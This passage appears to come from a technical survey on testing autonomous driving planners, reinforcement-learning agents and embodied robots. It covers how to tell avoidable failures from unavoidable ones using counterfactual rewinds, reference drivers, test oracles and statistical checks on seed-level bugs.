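The reference policy can take over partway through the tested agent's run. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues, 2020) has it take over shortly before the crash. The paper tests a hand-written planner, but the method also works for trained agents. The planner controls only the car's speed, slowing down for the nearest vehicle in a fan-shaped area ahead. Three settings determine how it brakes and how wide or narrow the fan can become.

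The tests took place at a simulated junction without traffic lights, under Japanese rules, so cars drive on the left. In one scene an oncoming car turns right across the planner's path, and in the other a car crosses from the side. Trained agents drove the other cars. For each scene, Nishiyama and colleagues combined 50 of these agents with 300 starting layouts, which gives 15,000 tests. They did this once with agents that drove in similar ways and once with agents that drove in varied ways. After each collision, they proceeded as follows:

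1. They returned the simulation to its state two seconds before the collision, a period based on research into drivers' reaction times.
2. They reran it from there with up to 100 other combinations of the planner's settings. If one combination avoided the collision, they called the failure planner-specific.
3. If none did, a cautious learned driver took over from the same point. If it avoided the collision, they called the failure generic.
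4. They classed the remaining collisions as unavoidable.

Nothing in the simulator is random, and the other cars respond to whatever the new driver does instead of repeating their earlier movements.

The cautious driver relies on a threat function,

𝒯^η(s, a) = P(the run ends in failure | take action a in state s, then follow η),

where η is a baseline policy. Nishiyama and colleagues used a baseline that acts entirely at random. Suppose that a car is crossing ahead. If braking now and driving randomly afterwards leads to a crash in 10% of runs, and accelerating now leads to one in 60%, the threat is 0.1 for braking and 0.6 for accelerating. Every tenth of a second, the driver samples 30 actions and takes the one with the lowest threat.

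The driver never drives at random, because it makes a new choice at each step. It uses the random baseline only to find actions that leave plenty of room for later mistakes. This makes it cautious but not optimal. It also estimates the threat with a neural network, and the estimates can be wrong.

| Scene | Other drivers | Collisions | Planner-specific | Generic | Unavoidable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
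| Right turn | Similar | 100 | 52 | 20 | 28 |
| Right turn | Varied | 153 | 75 | 63 | 15 |
| Crossing | Similar | 23 | 12 | 0 | 11 |
| Crossing | Varied | 235 | 102 | 53 | 80 |

Of the 511 collisions, 377 were avoidable by one method or the other. The share classed as unavoidable ranged from 10% to 48%. Nishiyama and colleagues describe the share in the last row as about a quarter, but 80 of 235 is 34%.

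Some of the collisions in the last column look unavoidable. In one group, near the start of the course, another car left its lane and drove straight at the planner's car. A better driver than the cautious one might have avoided some of the others.

### When a change of settings is the only test

In *Generating Avoidable Collision Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2020), Calò, Arcaini and colleagues define a collision as avoidable if the same system could have prevented it with a different configuration. They worked with a path planner supplied by an industrial partner. Their definition requires no knowledge of driving and no second agent, and the successful configuration shows the developer one way to prevent the collision.

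If a collision counts as avoidable only when new settings prevent it, the definition can miss collisions that another driver would avoid. In the tests by Nishiyama and colleagues, new settings failed to prevent 270 collisions, but the cautious driver avoided 136 of them. If they had stopped after trying the settings, they would have classed about twice as many collisions as unavoidable. Tran, Riviere and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reference Benchmarks with Avoidability Criteria for Evaluating Autonomous Driving Systems*, object to the definition because a collision may come from a flaw in the system's perception, planning logic or controls that no choice of settings can repair.

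A change of settings that prevents one failure may not be a usable repair. In one of the planner-specific failures, the car ahead stopped at a corner. The planner braked, lost sight of that car because the planner's fan had become too narrow, accelerated again and hit it. A wider fan would have prevented this collision but could change how the planner behaves elsewhere. Every planner-specific failure has some combination of settings that avoids it, but there may be no single combination that avoids them all.

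Calò and colleagues also found more avoidable collisions when they searched simultaneously for a collision and a configuration that prevents it. Their partner's usual practice was to search for the collision first and then for the configuration. This sometimes found no avoidable collisions, because the first search favored collisions so severe that no configuration could prevent them. Any fuzzer that looks for the worst outcome and checks afterwards whether it was avoidable may have the same problem.

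### Mistakes made before the rewind

If a reference policy avoids the crash after a rewind and nothing is random, the crash was also avoidable from the original starting state, because an agent could follow the tested policy up to the rewind point and then switch to the reference policy. But if the reference policy fails after the rewind, the tested policy may have made its mistake before that point.

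The late-braking car can still stop until the gap falls to 25 m, about 1.6 seconds before it hits the lorry. A two-second rewind therefore shows that the crash was avoidable, but after a one-second rewind even a perfect driver would crash. The rewind needed also depends on speed. A car travelling at 40 m/s needs 100 m to stop. If it too waits until the last 20 m to brake, its final chance to stop comes about 2.5 seconds before impact, so a two-second rewind would make the crash look unavoidable.

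In the simulator that Nishiyama and colleagues used, cars drive at no more than 2 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s², so two seconds is just long enough to stop from top speed. But stopping doesn't always help at a junction. A car that has already entered another car's path may be hit even if it stops, and the decision to enter could have come more than two seconds before the collision. Some of the 134 collisions classed as unavoidable may be of this kind.

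Nishiyama and colleagues kept the rewind short because restarting further back could turn the run into a completely different one. A short rewind makes sense for judging whether an emergency system could have prevented the crash at the last moment. To find out whether the planner was at fault, a tester would also have to rewind further, if necessary to the starting state. Trying several restart points is useful because a weak reference policy that starts earlier also has more time to make its own mistakes. In *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Ghodsi, Hari and colleagues similarly generate possible paths for a scenario and identify the safe ones that begin at different times.

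### A careful human as the reference

Regulators use a reference driver too. UN Regulation 157, from 2021, was the first global regulation for approving automated driving systems. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains that the regulation provides two driver models for three types of motorway event. The models separate preventable scenarios, in which the system should avoid an accident, from unpreventable ones, in which it can only make the accident less severe.

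Under this standard, a failure counts as avoidable only if a careful and competent human would have avoided it, which can exclude many failures that were physically avoidable. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association has published a model of such a human driver. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and the brakes then take 0.6 seconds to reach their full deceleration of 7.6 m/s². At 20 m/s, the driver travels 23 m before the brakes begin to work, about 11.5 m while the braking force builds up and about 20.7 m after that. The total stopping distance is about 55 m, compared with 25 m for the ideal driver in the lorry example.

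By this standard, the late-braking car's crash from 40 m was unpreventable, although a machine that reacted within three quarters of a second would have stopped in time. A regulator may accept this if the aim is for automated cars to be at least as safe as a good human driver. But a tester looking for faults should not take "unpreventable" to mean that no policy could have done better.

Tran and colleagues built their tests around the Japanese model of a careful driver. For oncoming vehicles that make a U-turn or swerve around an obstacle, they calculate whether the careful driver would crash at each combination of speeds and distances. In one U-turn scenario, with the tested car at 20 km/h and the other at 10 km/h, the driver crashes if the turn begins 15 m away but not if it begins 16 m away.

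They then ran eight driving systems in scenarios just on the avoidable side of this boundary: six learned agents, Autoware (an open-source system that some commercial driverless taxis and buses use), and Autoware with an added emergency brake. The systems crashed in 176 of 426 runs (41%). The scenarios were deliberately difficult, so this isn't a typical crash rate. In every scenario, at least one system avoided a collision in at least one run. This supports the boundary calculation, which simplifies vehicles to flat rectangles and assumes a fixed path for the oncoming one.

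### How the choice of reference changes the verdict

The same experiments show how completely a weak reference policy can hide faults. In six low-speed swerve scenarios, a learned agent called LAV avoided a collision in all 18 of its runs. The other five learned agents avoided a collision in only one of their 90 runs, and four of them, including Late Fusion and TransFuser, crashed every time. A tester who used TransFuser as the reference policy for Late Fusion would have excused all 18 of its crashes, which would have counted as faults if the reference had been LAV.

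Models of careful drivers also disagree, though less. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, trained a simulated car to cause collisions with a tested one. They replayed 408 of these collisions with each of three reference drivers controlling the tested car's brakes. Their main reference, one of the models in Regulation 157, avoided 88.7% of the collisions. The other two avoided 79.7% and 97.1%. All three avoided the same 73.8% and all three failed to avoid 2.2%, so for the remaining 24%, whether a collision counted as avoidable depended on which driver the tester chose.

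Xiao and colleagues prove that the share of collisions their main reference avoided can't exceed the share that some driver could have avoided in the same replay. They apply the argument at the start of this section to each collision and then average the results. The same argument works for several references together, because a success by any one of them proves that the collision was avoidable. A tester who only wants to know what was avoidable can therefore count every collision that at least one reference avoided, which here raises the proven share from 88.7% to 97.8%. Adding a bad driver to the group can't lower this share, because its failures aren't counted.

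The three reference drivers can only brake, so they avoid collisions less reliably in some places than in others. In tests at German roundabouts, the main reference avoided 57.5% of the collisions. Xiao and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the many side-on conflicts there, where braking helps less. Steering might have prevented some of the remaining collisions.

The replays also keep the other car on its original path whatever the tested car does. A real driver might respond to early braking by slowing down or changing lanes, which could prevent a collision or cause one. The proof therefore holds for the replay but not necessarily for traffic that reacts. Nishiyama and colleagues avoided this limitation by letting the other cars respond.

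Regulators have not settled on one reference. A proposed amendment to UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, part of the United Nations' work on vehicle rules, would treat the competent and careful driver as a general concept. Manufacturers would have to explain how they apply it and could combine several approaches.

### Rules that assign blame

Driving benchmarks often use a simpler test that needs no second driver. It decides who was at fault from the positions and movements of the vehicles at the moment of contact. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) follows the rules of nuPlan, an earlier driving benchmark:

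| Situation at contact | Is the tested car at fault? |
|---|---|
| The tested car is standing still | No |
| The tested car drives into a stationary vehicle | Yes |
| The tested car closes in on a vehicle ahead | Yes |
| Another vehicle hits the tested car from behind | Only if the tested car was changing lanes |

Under these rules, a car can be at fault even when no driver could have stopped, as when it starts 10 m from the stationary lorry at 20 m/s. If a car brakes sharply for no reason and is hit from behind, it is not at fault, although it could easily have prevented the collision by driving on.

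The rules are more useful for removing collisions that the simulator creates. Many simulators replay recorded traffic, so a car behind the tested car keeps going even if the tested car slows down. With replayed traffic, *AETHER* (2026), a testbed for automated driving, records 200 collisions with other vehicles in which the tested car was not at fault, and 98% of them were rear-end collisions. The tested car had braked harder than 4 m/s² in the preceding two seconds in only 6% of the 200, so sudden braking explains few of them. When the other traffic could react, collisions in which the tested car was not at fault fell by 28 per 100 drives, while those in which it was at fault showed no clear change.

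## How far failure counts overstate faults, and what they miss

Checking whether a failure was avoidable takes extra runs, a planner or a second agent. This is worth doing only if unavoidable failures are common, and in measurements so far their share has ranged from none of an agent's failures to all of them. Failure counts also miss some faults, because an agent can be at fault in a run that never meets the failure condition.

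### Eight oracles on three games

Eniser and colleagues made the most detailed comparison. They trained one agent for each of three games and ran their testing tool on each agent eight times, for 24 hours each time. The agents were fairly good. For instance, the Highway agent earned an average reward of 21 out of a possible 30 or so.

Eight oracles judged the starting states that the fuzzer produced. The table gives the average number of reports per run in Highway, the only game small enough to check perfectly. The figure for the extended oracle comes from Enişer, who later repeated the experiment.

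| Oracle | What it reports | Reports in Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Failure-only | Every failure under one random seed | Over 79.8, with many false alarms |
| Fixed rule | States where the policy's first action differs from its action in a harder version that it survives | 40.3 correct ones |
| Basic seed-bug | Failures where the policy survives a harder version under the same seed | 71.2 |
| Perfect seed-bug | Failures that some course of action avoids under the same seed | 79.8 |
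| Bug | States where the policy fails more often than in a harder version | 553.2 |
| Seed-bug, then bug | Basic seed-bugs that repeated runs confirm | Close to 71.2 |
| Perfect bug | States where the policy fails more often than the best policy would | 588.7 |
| Extended seed-bug | Failures in easier versions of states that the policy survives | About 16,000 |

The basic seed-bug oracle found 89% of the seed-bugs, and it can't raise false alarms as long as the harder versions really are harder. In the rerun it found 73.5 of 82.0 seed-bugs, almost the same share.

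The bug oracle's 94% is less reliable because chance affects its estimates. Suppose a policy fails 5% of the time from a state and from every harder version of it. About 8% of the harder versions would then show no failures in 50 runs, so with up to 500 versions to try, the oracle would almost certainly find one that looks better and report the state. The report is correct only if some other policy fails less than 5% of the time from that state. The two oracles could have picked different states even though their totals, 553.2 and 588.7, are close.

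The fixed rule is modeled on earlier tests of driving software. A decision that works in heavier traffic should also work in lighter traffic, so the rule checks whether the policy makes the same decision in both. It could not have outperformed the basic seed-bug oracle, because its reports are correct only when the policy fails from a state and survives a harder version of it, and the basic oracle reports every such case it tries. The rule missed more than 40% of the basic oracle's finds because the policy took the same first action in both versions and went wrong later in the easier one. A tester who compares single decisions would also miss these cases.

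### Half of the crashes in Lunar Lander

In Lunar Lander, the failure-only oracle reported far more states than the basic seed-bug oracle, which reported 59.1 on average. To find out why, Eniser and colleagues searched for a safe landing from the states from which the policy had crashed, and found that at least half of those crashes were unavoidable.

Enişer's search works depth-first, trying one sequence of actions to the end before backing up to try another, and has 15 minutes for each state. The lander has four actions at every step, so there are about a million sequences of ten steps and a trillion of twenty. The search can rule them all out in 15 minutes only if every sequence ends in a crash fairly soon. If Enişer left unfinished searches out of the count, as "at least" suggests, the true share of unavoidable crashes may be well above half.

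Enişer blames the way the fuzzer makes its starting states. It can take up to 25 random actions before the policy takes control, and a lander easily becomes unrecoverable in that time. Letting the tested policy choose the actions in a fifth of these random walks raised the number of seed-bugs found from 15.3 to 34.6. However, the fuzzer also collected states almost twice as fast with this setting, which could explain most of the gain. In runs without the filter that rejects states similar to earlier ones, the two settings produced states equally fast, and using the policy still raised the number of seed-bugs from 167.2 to 261.0.

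BipedalWalker also had many more failures than confirmed seed-bugs, which numbered only 13.3. Eniser and colleagues didn't report separately how many of the other falls were avoidable. In those falls, the robot may have already been toppling when the policy took over, or the policy may have been equally bad on rougher ground.

### Puzzles with and without dead ends

Steinmetz and colleagues could calculate the exact shares of avoidable and unavoidable failures in their planning experiments, because they had a perfect test of whether each puzzle state could still be solved. A failure here means never reaching the goal.

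In the six puzzle families without dead ends where the policy sometimes failed, every failure was avoidable, so a failure count was also a count of bug states. In a seventh family, Gripper, the policy solved every test state. The other three families have dead ends, and there the result was close to the reverse:

| Puzzle family | Test states per puzzle | Solved by the policy | Share of failures that were avoidable |
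|---|---|---|---|
| Floortile | 186.2 | 1.5 | 4.6% |
| Matching Blocksworld | 139.3 | 8.0 | 1.1% |
| Spanner | 142.8 | 2.9 | 0% |

In Spanner, a worker walks one way along a path, collecting the spanners needed to tighten nuts at the end, and can't go back for one left behind. The policy solved every solvable test state, so it appears to have no faults, but a failure-only oracle would still have reported about 140 failures per puzzle.

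The fuzzer's quick check for unreachable goals evidently missed most of the dead ends, so a quick filter on starting states does not guarantee that the remaining failures are faults.

In one family, the fuzzer's bias towards difficult states lowered the share of test states that were bug states. With the bias on, the fuzzer looks at the states one move ahead and adds those from which the policy fails to its collection. In Matching Blocksworld this lowered the share from 5.9% to 1.1%, because states from which the policy fails are often unsolvable. In Satellite, where actions can be undone, it raised the share from 16.9% to 85.7%. In Floortile it made little difference.

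### A bound for ordinary starting states

Most of the figures so far come from states that a fuzzer reached by forcing actions on the agent. For ordinary starting states, which the simulator draws at random, a tester can put an upper limit on the share of failures that are unavoidable without solving any of them.

Failure rates set a limit here too, as they did for Kang and colleagues' filter in CARLA. Every agent fails from a state where failure is unavoidable, so if the reference policy fails in 2.5% of runs and the tested agent fails in 7.2% of runs from the same states, at most about 35% of the tested agent's failures are unavoidable.

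The argument also works when chance plays a part. P*_φ(s) is never higher than the reference policy's failure probability, so averaging over the starting states gives

unavoidable share = average P*_φ(s) / average P_φ(π, s) ≤ average P_φ(π_ref, s) / average P_φ(π, s).

Kang and colleagues drew 1,000 random starting states for each tested agent. If the reference policy started from the same states, the 35% bound applies to that sample. If it started from different states drawn in the same way, sampling error means that, with 1,000 runs for each agent, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 54%. If the states came from a different source, the bound does not hold.

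In Mountain Car and BipedalWalker, the reference policies never failed in random testing. If the tested agents started from the same states, all their failures were avoidable. If they started from other random states, failure could have been unavoidable from up to about 0.3% of them, since that rate is compatible with 1,000 runs without a failure. The tested agents failed in 1.1% and 1.6% of their runs respectively, so up to 27% and 19% of those failures could have been unavoidable.

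These figures are upper bounds, and the real shares are probably lower because the reference policy also makes avoidable mistakes. Using a stronger reference policy or counting only the states where every available agent fails lowers the bounds. The bounds do not apply to the output of a fuzzer that seeks out difficult states.

### Why the shares differ so much

| Task | Origin of the test states | Unavoidable share of failures |
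|---|---|---|
| Six puzzle families without dead ends | Forced moves, at most 5 per walk | 0% |
| Three puzzle families with dead ends | Forced moves, at most 5 per walk | 95.4% to 100% |
| Lunar Lander | Up to 25 forced actions per walk | At least 50% |
| CARLA | Random ordinary starts | At most about 35%, if both agents had the same starts |

The following explanation is an inference from these figures, and none of the studies was designed to test it. Failure counts overstate faults when the task has dead ends and the test procedure can also put the agent in one before the agent has made a decision. If the task has no dead ends, the counts don't overstate faults, however the tester creates the states. Forced actions seem to produce far more hopeless states than ordinary starts do in tasks that have dead ends.

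The first condition has strong support because it follows from the definition of an avoidable failure, and the puzzle results agree with it. The second depends on comparing different tasks, and a traffic junction can be dangerous even from an ordinary start. In Nishiyama and colleagues' simulated traffic scenes, which had random starting layouts, 10% to 48% of the collisions counted as unavoidable. The change in Matching Blocksworld when the fuzzer's bias was on is better evidence, since the puzzles and the policy stayed the same. A direct test would run one agent from both kinds of starting state in a single task with dead ends, then use a search to check whether each failure was avoidable.

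The share of failures that are unavoidable also depends on the agent's quality. Suppose 10 of 100 test states are hopeless. An agent that fails from those 10 and 40 others has 50 failures, and 20% of them are unavoidable. If retraining cuts the 40 to 2, the agent has 12 failures, and 83% of them are unavoidable. In Spanner, the extreme case, a policy with no known faults has only unavoidable failures. A failure count is therefore most misleading for the agents closest to being ready for use.

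### Bug states that pass a single run

The Highway results also show how much a single run can miss. The perfect seed-bug oracle found only 79.8 seed-bugs, while the perfect bug oracle found 588.7 bug states. Eniser and colleagues explain that the policy had survived many of these bug states under the one seed they tried. Neither the failure-only oracle nor the seed-bug oracles that examine only failing runs would report the states it survived.

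A tester can use the two totals to estimate roughly how many seeds are needed. If nearly all the seed-bugs occurred at bug states, one run from an average bug state exposed an avoidable failure about 14% of the time. If every bug state had that rate, ten seeds would expose 77% of the bug states and twenty would expose 95%. Rates vary between states, so the same number of seeds would expose fewer bug states than this.

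With more seeds, a failure-only oracle would also raise more false alarms, and it would eventually report almost every state with some risk, such as those on the road with hidden ice. The tester then has to find out what failure rate another policy could achieve and compare the agent's rate with it.

Eniser and colleagues tried a faster method that runs the basic seed-bug oracle first, then uses repeated runs to check only its reports. In Eniser's rerun, this took 0.6 seconds per Highway state, compared with 10.1 for the full bug oracle. It confirmed most of the seed-bugs but found far fewer bug states, because it never retests a state that passed the first run.

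This kind of miss was much rarer in Lunar Lander. There, the bug oracle found only slightly more bugs than the basic seed-bug oracle, and repeated runs confirmed 98% of the seed-bugs. The random variation in the force of each engine firing probably evens out over a landing, while in Highway a single car randomly entering the road can decide the outcome.

### Failures in easier versions of a passed test

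A failure-only oracle stops testing a state once the policy survives it. The extended seed-bug oracle goes on to try 500 easier versions of that state, and in the rerun it found about 16,000 failures in Highway and 17,000 in Lunar Lander.

These totals are far larger than the basic oracle's 73.5 reports, but the extended oracle also runs many more tests. At the speed Enişer measured, the fuzzer collects about 1,200 Highway states in 24 hours. If the policy survives most of them, the oracle tries more than half a million easier versions and reports a failure for about 3% of them.

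A failure-only oracle would also report these failures if the tester ran it on the easier versions, but it gives the tester no reason to try them. The extended oracle uses each passed test to create new ones. If the changed states really are easier, the tester needs no search or second agent to know that the new tests are solvable.

### Runs that succeed badly

Failure counts also miss wasteful or risky behavior, because an agent can behave that way and still reach its goal. Steinmetz and colleagues tested a policy in Gripper, a puzzle about carrying balls between rooms, and it solved all the test states. An oracle that checks only for failure would have found no faults, but the plan-shortening program Aras found a shorter solution for 90.1% of the policy's runs.

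Robots that follow spoken or written instructions have the same problem. In *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied four models that steer a robot through simulated homes to find an object. In one run the robot took 367 steps to reach a toilet. When the testers first sent it towards another object and then back to its original task, it needed only 113 steps in total.

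They made this kind of comparison in four ways. Besides the detour, they replaced one action halfway through the run, narrowed the camera's field of view, or changed the lighting and furniture materials. None of these changes should help a robot that already takes the shortest route, but on average 31.9% of the changed runs were shorter than the originals. Replacing an action produced shorter runs least often (20.3%), and changing the lighting and materials did so most often (37.0%). Many of the differences were large. For one model on short tasks, the detour led to a shorter run 67.2% of the time, and in 45.9% of cases it saved more than a fifth of the steps.

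Each shorter run proves that the original route was longer than necessary, since the walls and the target were in the same places and the robot could have made the same moves. The robot's original choices may still have been reasonable, because a robot that doesn't know where the toilet is has to search for it, and a sensible search can begin in the wrong room. The 31.9% figure also doesn't measure how often these robots waste steps. Like other comparisons of this kind, it misses errors that a robot repeats in every run, and a robot whose routes vary a lot will often do better the second time by luck.

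Wu and colleagues also measure efficiency only in steps, and acknowledge that a shorter route may use more energy. They add that safety may matter more than speed in healthcare.

Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots*, looked at how a robot arm moves while it completes a task. They tested five models that turn camera images and an instruction such as "pick the apple" into movements, starting with 1,864 simulated runs that had passed the usual success check. From each run they made five new tests, which replaced the verb with a synonym, added an irrelevant object, changed the brightness, moved the target, or told the robot not to do the task. The first three changes should leave the arm's path much the same, and the other two should alter it.

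To compare paths they used the Fréchet distance. If two people walk along the two paths without turning back, each at any speed they like, this is the length of the shortest rope that could connect them throughout. The testers tried limits of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 m on how far the paths could differ before they counted a changed path as a violation. Of the 9,320 new runs, 4,295 failed the success check, which leaves 5,025 that passed:

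| Distance limit | Violations among runs that passed the success check | Share of those runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 3,527 | 70% |
| 0.2 m | 1,991 | 40% |
| 0.3 m | 882 | 18% |

The choice of limit largely determines these numbers. Valle and colleagues set the limits at roughly the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the distances observed in a preliminary analysis, so many pairs could be expected to violate the strictest limit and few the loosest. The testers call a violation a potential fault, and a different path may be just as good. For example, an arm can reach an apple from the left or the right, and the two paths may be more than 10 cm apart.

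The better evidence comes from a sample of 192 failures, half from each kind of check. Two experts watched the videos and described what had gone wrong. They saw unstable grasps, collisions, jerky corrections and needlessly long movements. The success check often passed runs with such problems because the object ended up in the right place. This sample shows that the problems exist, but not how common they are.

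Without comparing runs, a tester could catch some of the faults that failure counts miss. A collision or a dropped object is visible in a single state, so a failure-only oracle would report it if the tester added it to the failure condition. But every state along a detour may be harmless, so the tester needs a shorter route to compare it with to recognize that the robot wasted steps.

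## Avoidable given what knowledge of chance

Suppose an agent must choose between two mountain roads, and the simulator has 100 equally likely random seeds. On road A, a rockfall causes a crash under one seed. On road B, ice causes a crash under 30 seeds, but not under the one with the rockfall. The agent can't see either danger in advance.

An agent that always takes road A crashes in one run out of 100. Road B was clear under that run's seed, so the run is a seed-bug. But road A is still the better choice, because an agent that switched to road B would crash 30 times as often.

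Road B looks better only to someone who already knows which seed came up, so Eniser and colleagues call seed-bugs just a pragmatic stand-in for bug states. Testers differ on whether the alternative policy need only succeed under that seed, must do better on average, or must be safe whatever happens.

### Three standards for the same agent

| Standard | Agent that takes road A | Agent that takes road B |
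|---|---|---|
| One seed | At fault under 1 seed in 100 | At fault under 30 seeds in 100 |
| Failure probability | Not at fault | At fault: crashes 29 percentage points more often than necessary |
| Every outcome | Not at fault | Not at fault |

The last row follows the standard of Jain and colleagues, who count a failure as avoidable only if some policy is certain to avoid it. Neither road is certain to be safe, so even a failure by the agent that takes road B counts as unavoidable. If there were a third road with no dangers, both agents' failures would count as avoidable under every standard.

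The standards are nested. If the model is accurate, any state where the agent is at fault under the every-outcome standard is also one where it is at fault under the probability standard. Every bug state under the probability standard also produces a seed-bug under at least one seed. Otherwise the best policy would fail under every seed that defeats the tested agent, so it would fail at least as often as the agent, and the state would not be a bug state. Judging by single seeds therefore finds every bug state if the tester tries enough seeds, but it also counts bad luck as the agent's fault.

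How many seed-bugs are just bad luck depends on the task. Suppose an agent has to guess ten coin flips, and one wrong guess counts as failure. Every policy fails with probability 1,023/1,024, so every failure is bad luck. But for any given seed, some policy happens to guess all ten flips correctly, so every failing run counts as a seed-bug. A search that tries every sequence of actions under a fixed seed will find that policy.

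The share of seeds that produce a seed-bug splits into two parts. Let C(s) be the share of seeds under which every policy fails from s. Then

seed-bug share = P_φ(π, s) − C(s) = [P_φ(π, s) − P*_φ(s)] + [P*_φ(s) − C(s)].

The first bracket is how much more often the agent fails than the best policy. The second is how much less often the best policy would fail if it knew the seed. For road A the brackets are 0 and 0.01, and for road B they are 0.29 and 0.01. In the coin game the whole share comes from the second bracket. Because the second bracket is the same for every agent, a tester can compare two agents fairly by counting their seed-bugs from the same states over many seeds. A count for one agent alone doesn't show how many of its failures were bad luck.

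### What each standard costs to check

With relaxations, Enişer's one-seed check took an average of 0.6 seconds per Lunar Lander state, while the check of failure probabilities took 10.1 seconds. The one-seed check took 6.1 seconds in BipedalWalker, but a single check covers all three standards there because nothing is random once a run has begun. In planning tasks, the every-outcome standard often takes only a fraction of a second to check, but it needs a model that lists every possible outcome.

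Some testers avoid the choice by removing chance. Betten and colleagues fix the simulator's randomness for each test case to keep the analysis controlled. They add that if an agent chooses its actions partly at random, testers can make it predictable by having it always take its most likely action. This makes results repeatable, but it can change the agent. For example, an agent that turns left 51% of the time would then always turn left.

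He et al. train a challenger on records of the tested agent's behavior and assume that neither the agent nor the environment is random. By default, they report a bug whenever the challenger earns more reward, however small the difference. This rule is sound under their assumption, but in a random environment an agent would earn less reward than an exact copy of itself about half the time, unless ties were common or both runs had the same chance events.

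### Seed-bugs that were also bug states

In Lunar Lander, 98% of the seed-bugs that Eniser and colleagues reported were also bug states according to repeated runs. Eniser later repeated the experiment and got 99%.

To check a report, the tool runs the policy 50 times from the reported state and 50 times from the harder version that the policy had survived. The later experiment uses 30 runs from each. The tool confirms the report if the policy fails less often from the harder version.

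Sampling error can't explain a figure this high. If every report were luck and the policy failed equally often from both states, the harder state would show fewer failures in less than half of the checks, because some would end in a tie. For the check to confirm 98% of the reports, at least about 96% must reflect a real difference, since at most half of the remaining 4% would be confirmed by chance. This assumes that the 50 runs use new seeds and that the harder versions are no easier.

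The figure may be lower in tasks where a single chance event can decide the outcome, as on the mountain roads. Suppose a policy takes road A in light traffic and road B in heavy traffic, and traffic doesn't affect the rockfall or the ice. Under the rockfall seed, the policy crashes in light traffic and survives in heavy traffic, so the oracle reports a seed-bug in the light-traffic state. Over repeated runs, it would fail 1% of the time in light traffic and 30% of the time in heavy traffic, so the check would reject the report. For this policy, none of the seed-bugs in light traffic would be bug states.

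The 98% also applies only to seed-bugs that the relaxation oracle found. That oracle's evidence is a success by the tested policy, which has no access to the seed. A search through action sequences can pick the one sequence that happens to suit the seed, as in the coin game, so far more of the failures it reports may be avoidable only by luck.

### Fifty runs and up to 500 comparisons

The bug oracle is much more prone to sampling error, because it reports a state as soon as any one of up to 500 harder versions shows a lower failure rate.

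Eniser and colleagues don't estimate how often a harder version looks better by luck, but the binomial distribution can give a rough estimate. Suppose the policy fails in 5 of 50 runs from the tested state, a rate of 10%. A harder version looks better if the policy fails in at most 4 of 50 runs from it. The table shows how likely that is, assuming the runs are independent.

| True failure rate from every harder version | One given version looks better | At least one of 10 does | At least one of 500 does |
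|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.43 | 0.996 | Almost 1 |
| 20% | 0.018 | 0.17 | 0.9999 |
| 30% | 0.0002 | 0.002 | 0.08 |

If the policy fails no more often from the harder versions than from the tested state, ten comparisons will almost certainly produce a report. Even if it fails twice as often from every harder version, 500 comparisons will almost always include one in which the harder version looks better.

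Such a report may still be correct, but the comparison is no longer evidence for it. The oracle will report nearly any state from which the policy fails fairly often, including states where no policy could do better.

Eniser and colleagues judged 50 runs reasonable from limited experiments and left confidence bounds to future work. In a thesis written three years later, Enişer said the same about 30 runs. Neither text corrects for the number of comparisons, and using fewer runs doesn't help. If the agent fails 3 of 30 runs from the tested state and the true failure rate is 10% everywhere, the chance that it fails less often in at least one of ten harder versions is still above 0.99.

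The 98% figure avoids this problem because the tool made only one comparison for each report, with the harder version it had already chosen.

### Fresh runs and a stricter test

The same idea offers a remedy for the bug oracle:

1. The tester uses the first 50 runs from each state only to choose the most promising harder version.
2. The tester sets those results aside and runs the policy again, with new seeds, from the tested state and the chosen version.
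3. The tester reports a bug only if the difference in the new results is too large to be a plausible accident.

The number of harder versions tried in the first step no longer matters, because the new runs played no part in the choice, but the number of tested states still matters. If a tester accepts a 5% risk of error for each of 1,000 states, and no state has a real difference, the tests will produce about 50 false reports. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by 1,000, which keeps the risk of any false report to at most 5%.

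At this stricter level, a tester needs about 210 new runs from each of the two states to detect a difference between failure rates of 30% and 10% nine times out of ten. The total, about 420 runs, is less than 2% of the 25,050 that the oracle may already use on one state. Smaller differences require far more runs. Distinguishing 2% from 1% as reliably would take nearly 8,000 from each state.

A tester who doesn't want to make new runs could apply a stricter test to the old ones, but would miss many real bugs. Dividing the 5% limit by the 500 comparisons gives a new limit of 0.01%. With 50 runs per state, even a harder version on which the policy never failed would count as evidence only if the policy had failed at least 13 times from the tested state.

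The tester also has to see the failures. A policy that fails 1% of the time gets through 50 runs without a failure about 60% of the time. *ProbTest*, a tool for testing programs that involve chance, repeats a test enough times that a failure above a chosen rate would show up with a set probability. In the experiments with trained policies that *ProbTest* (2025) reports, the target probability was 95%, and the tool caught the failures about 99% of the time or more, including those of a policy that failed only about once in 1,000 runs. With enough runs, though, such a tool would also report the agent that takes road A.

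### What the agent's sensors cannot show

A random seed is one of several things that an agent can't see. Suppose a car approaches a junction with two exits, and a barrier closes one of them. The barrier is on the left in 40% of starting states and on the right in the rest, but the car can't see it until it is too close to stop. The car's best choice is to always turn left, and it still crashes in 40% of runs.

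A tester who reruns one of those crashes from its starting state will find that turning right avoids it. Fixing the seed or averaging over many seeds makes no difference, because the barrier's position is part of the starting state. When the barrier is on the left, the car always crashes, while a policy that turns right never does. The state therefore meets the formal definition of a bug state, although no driver with the same view could have known to turn right.

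The definition gives this result because it treats a policy as a rule that takes the whole state as input. Jain and colleagues also assume that the agent can observe the whole state. This assumption is harmless in a board game where every piece is visible, but it can be badly wrong in traffic.

Allowing only alternative policies with the same sensors as the agent is not enough to correct this, because "always turn right" needs no sensors and still avoids this particular crash. It succeeds only because the tester picked a state where turning right works.

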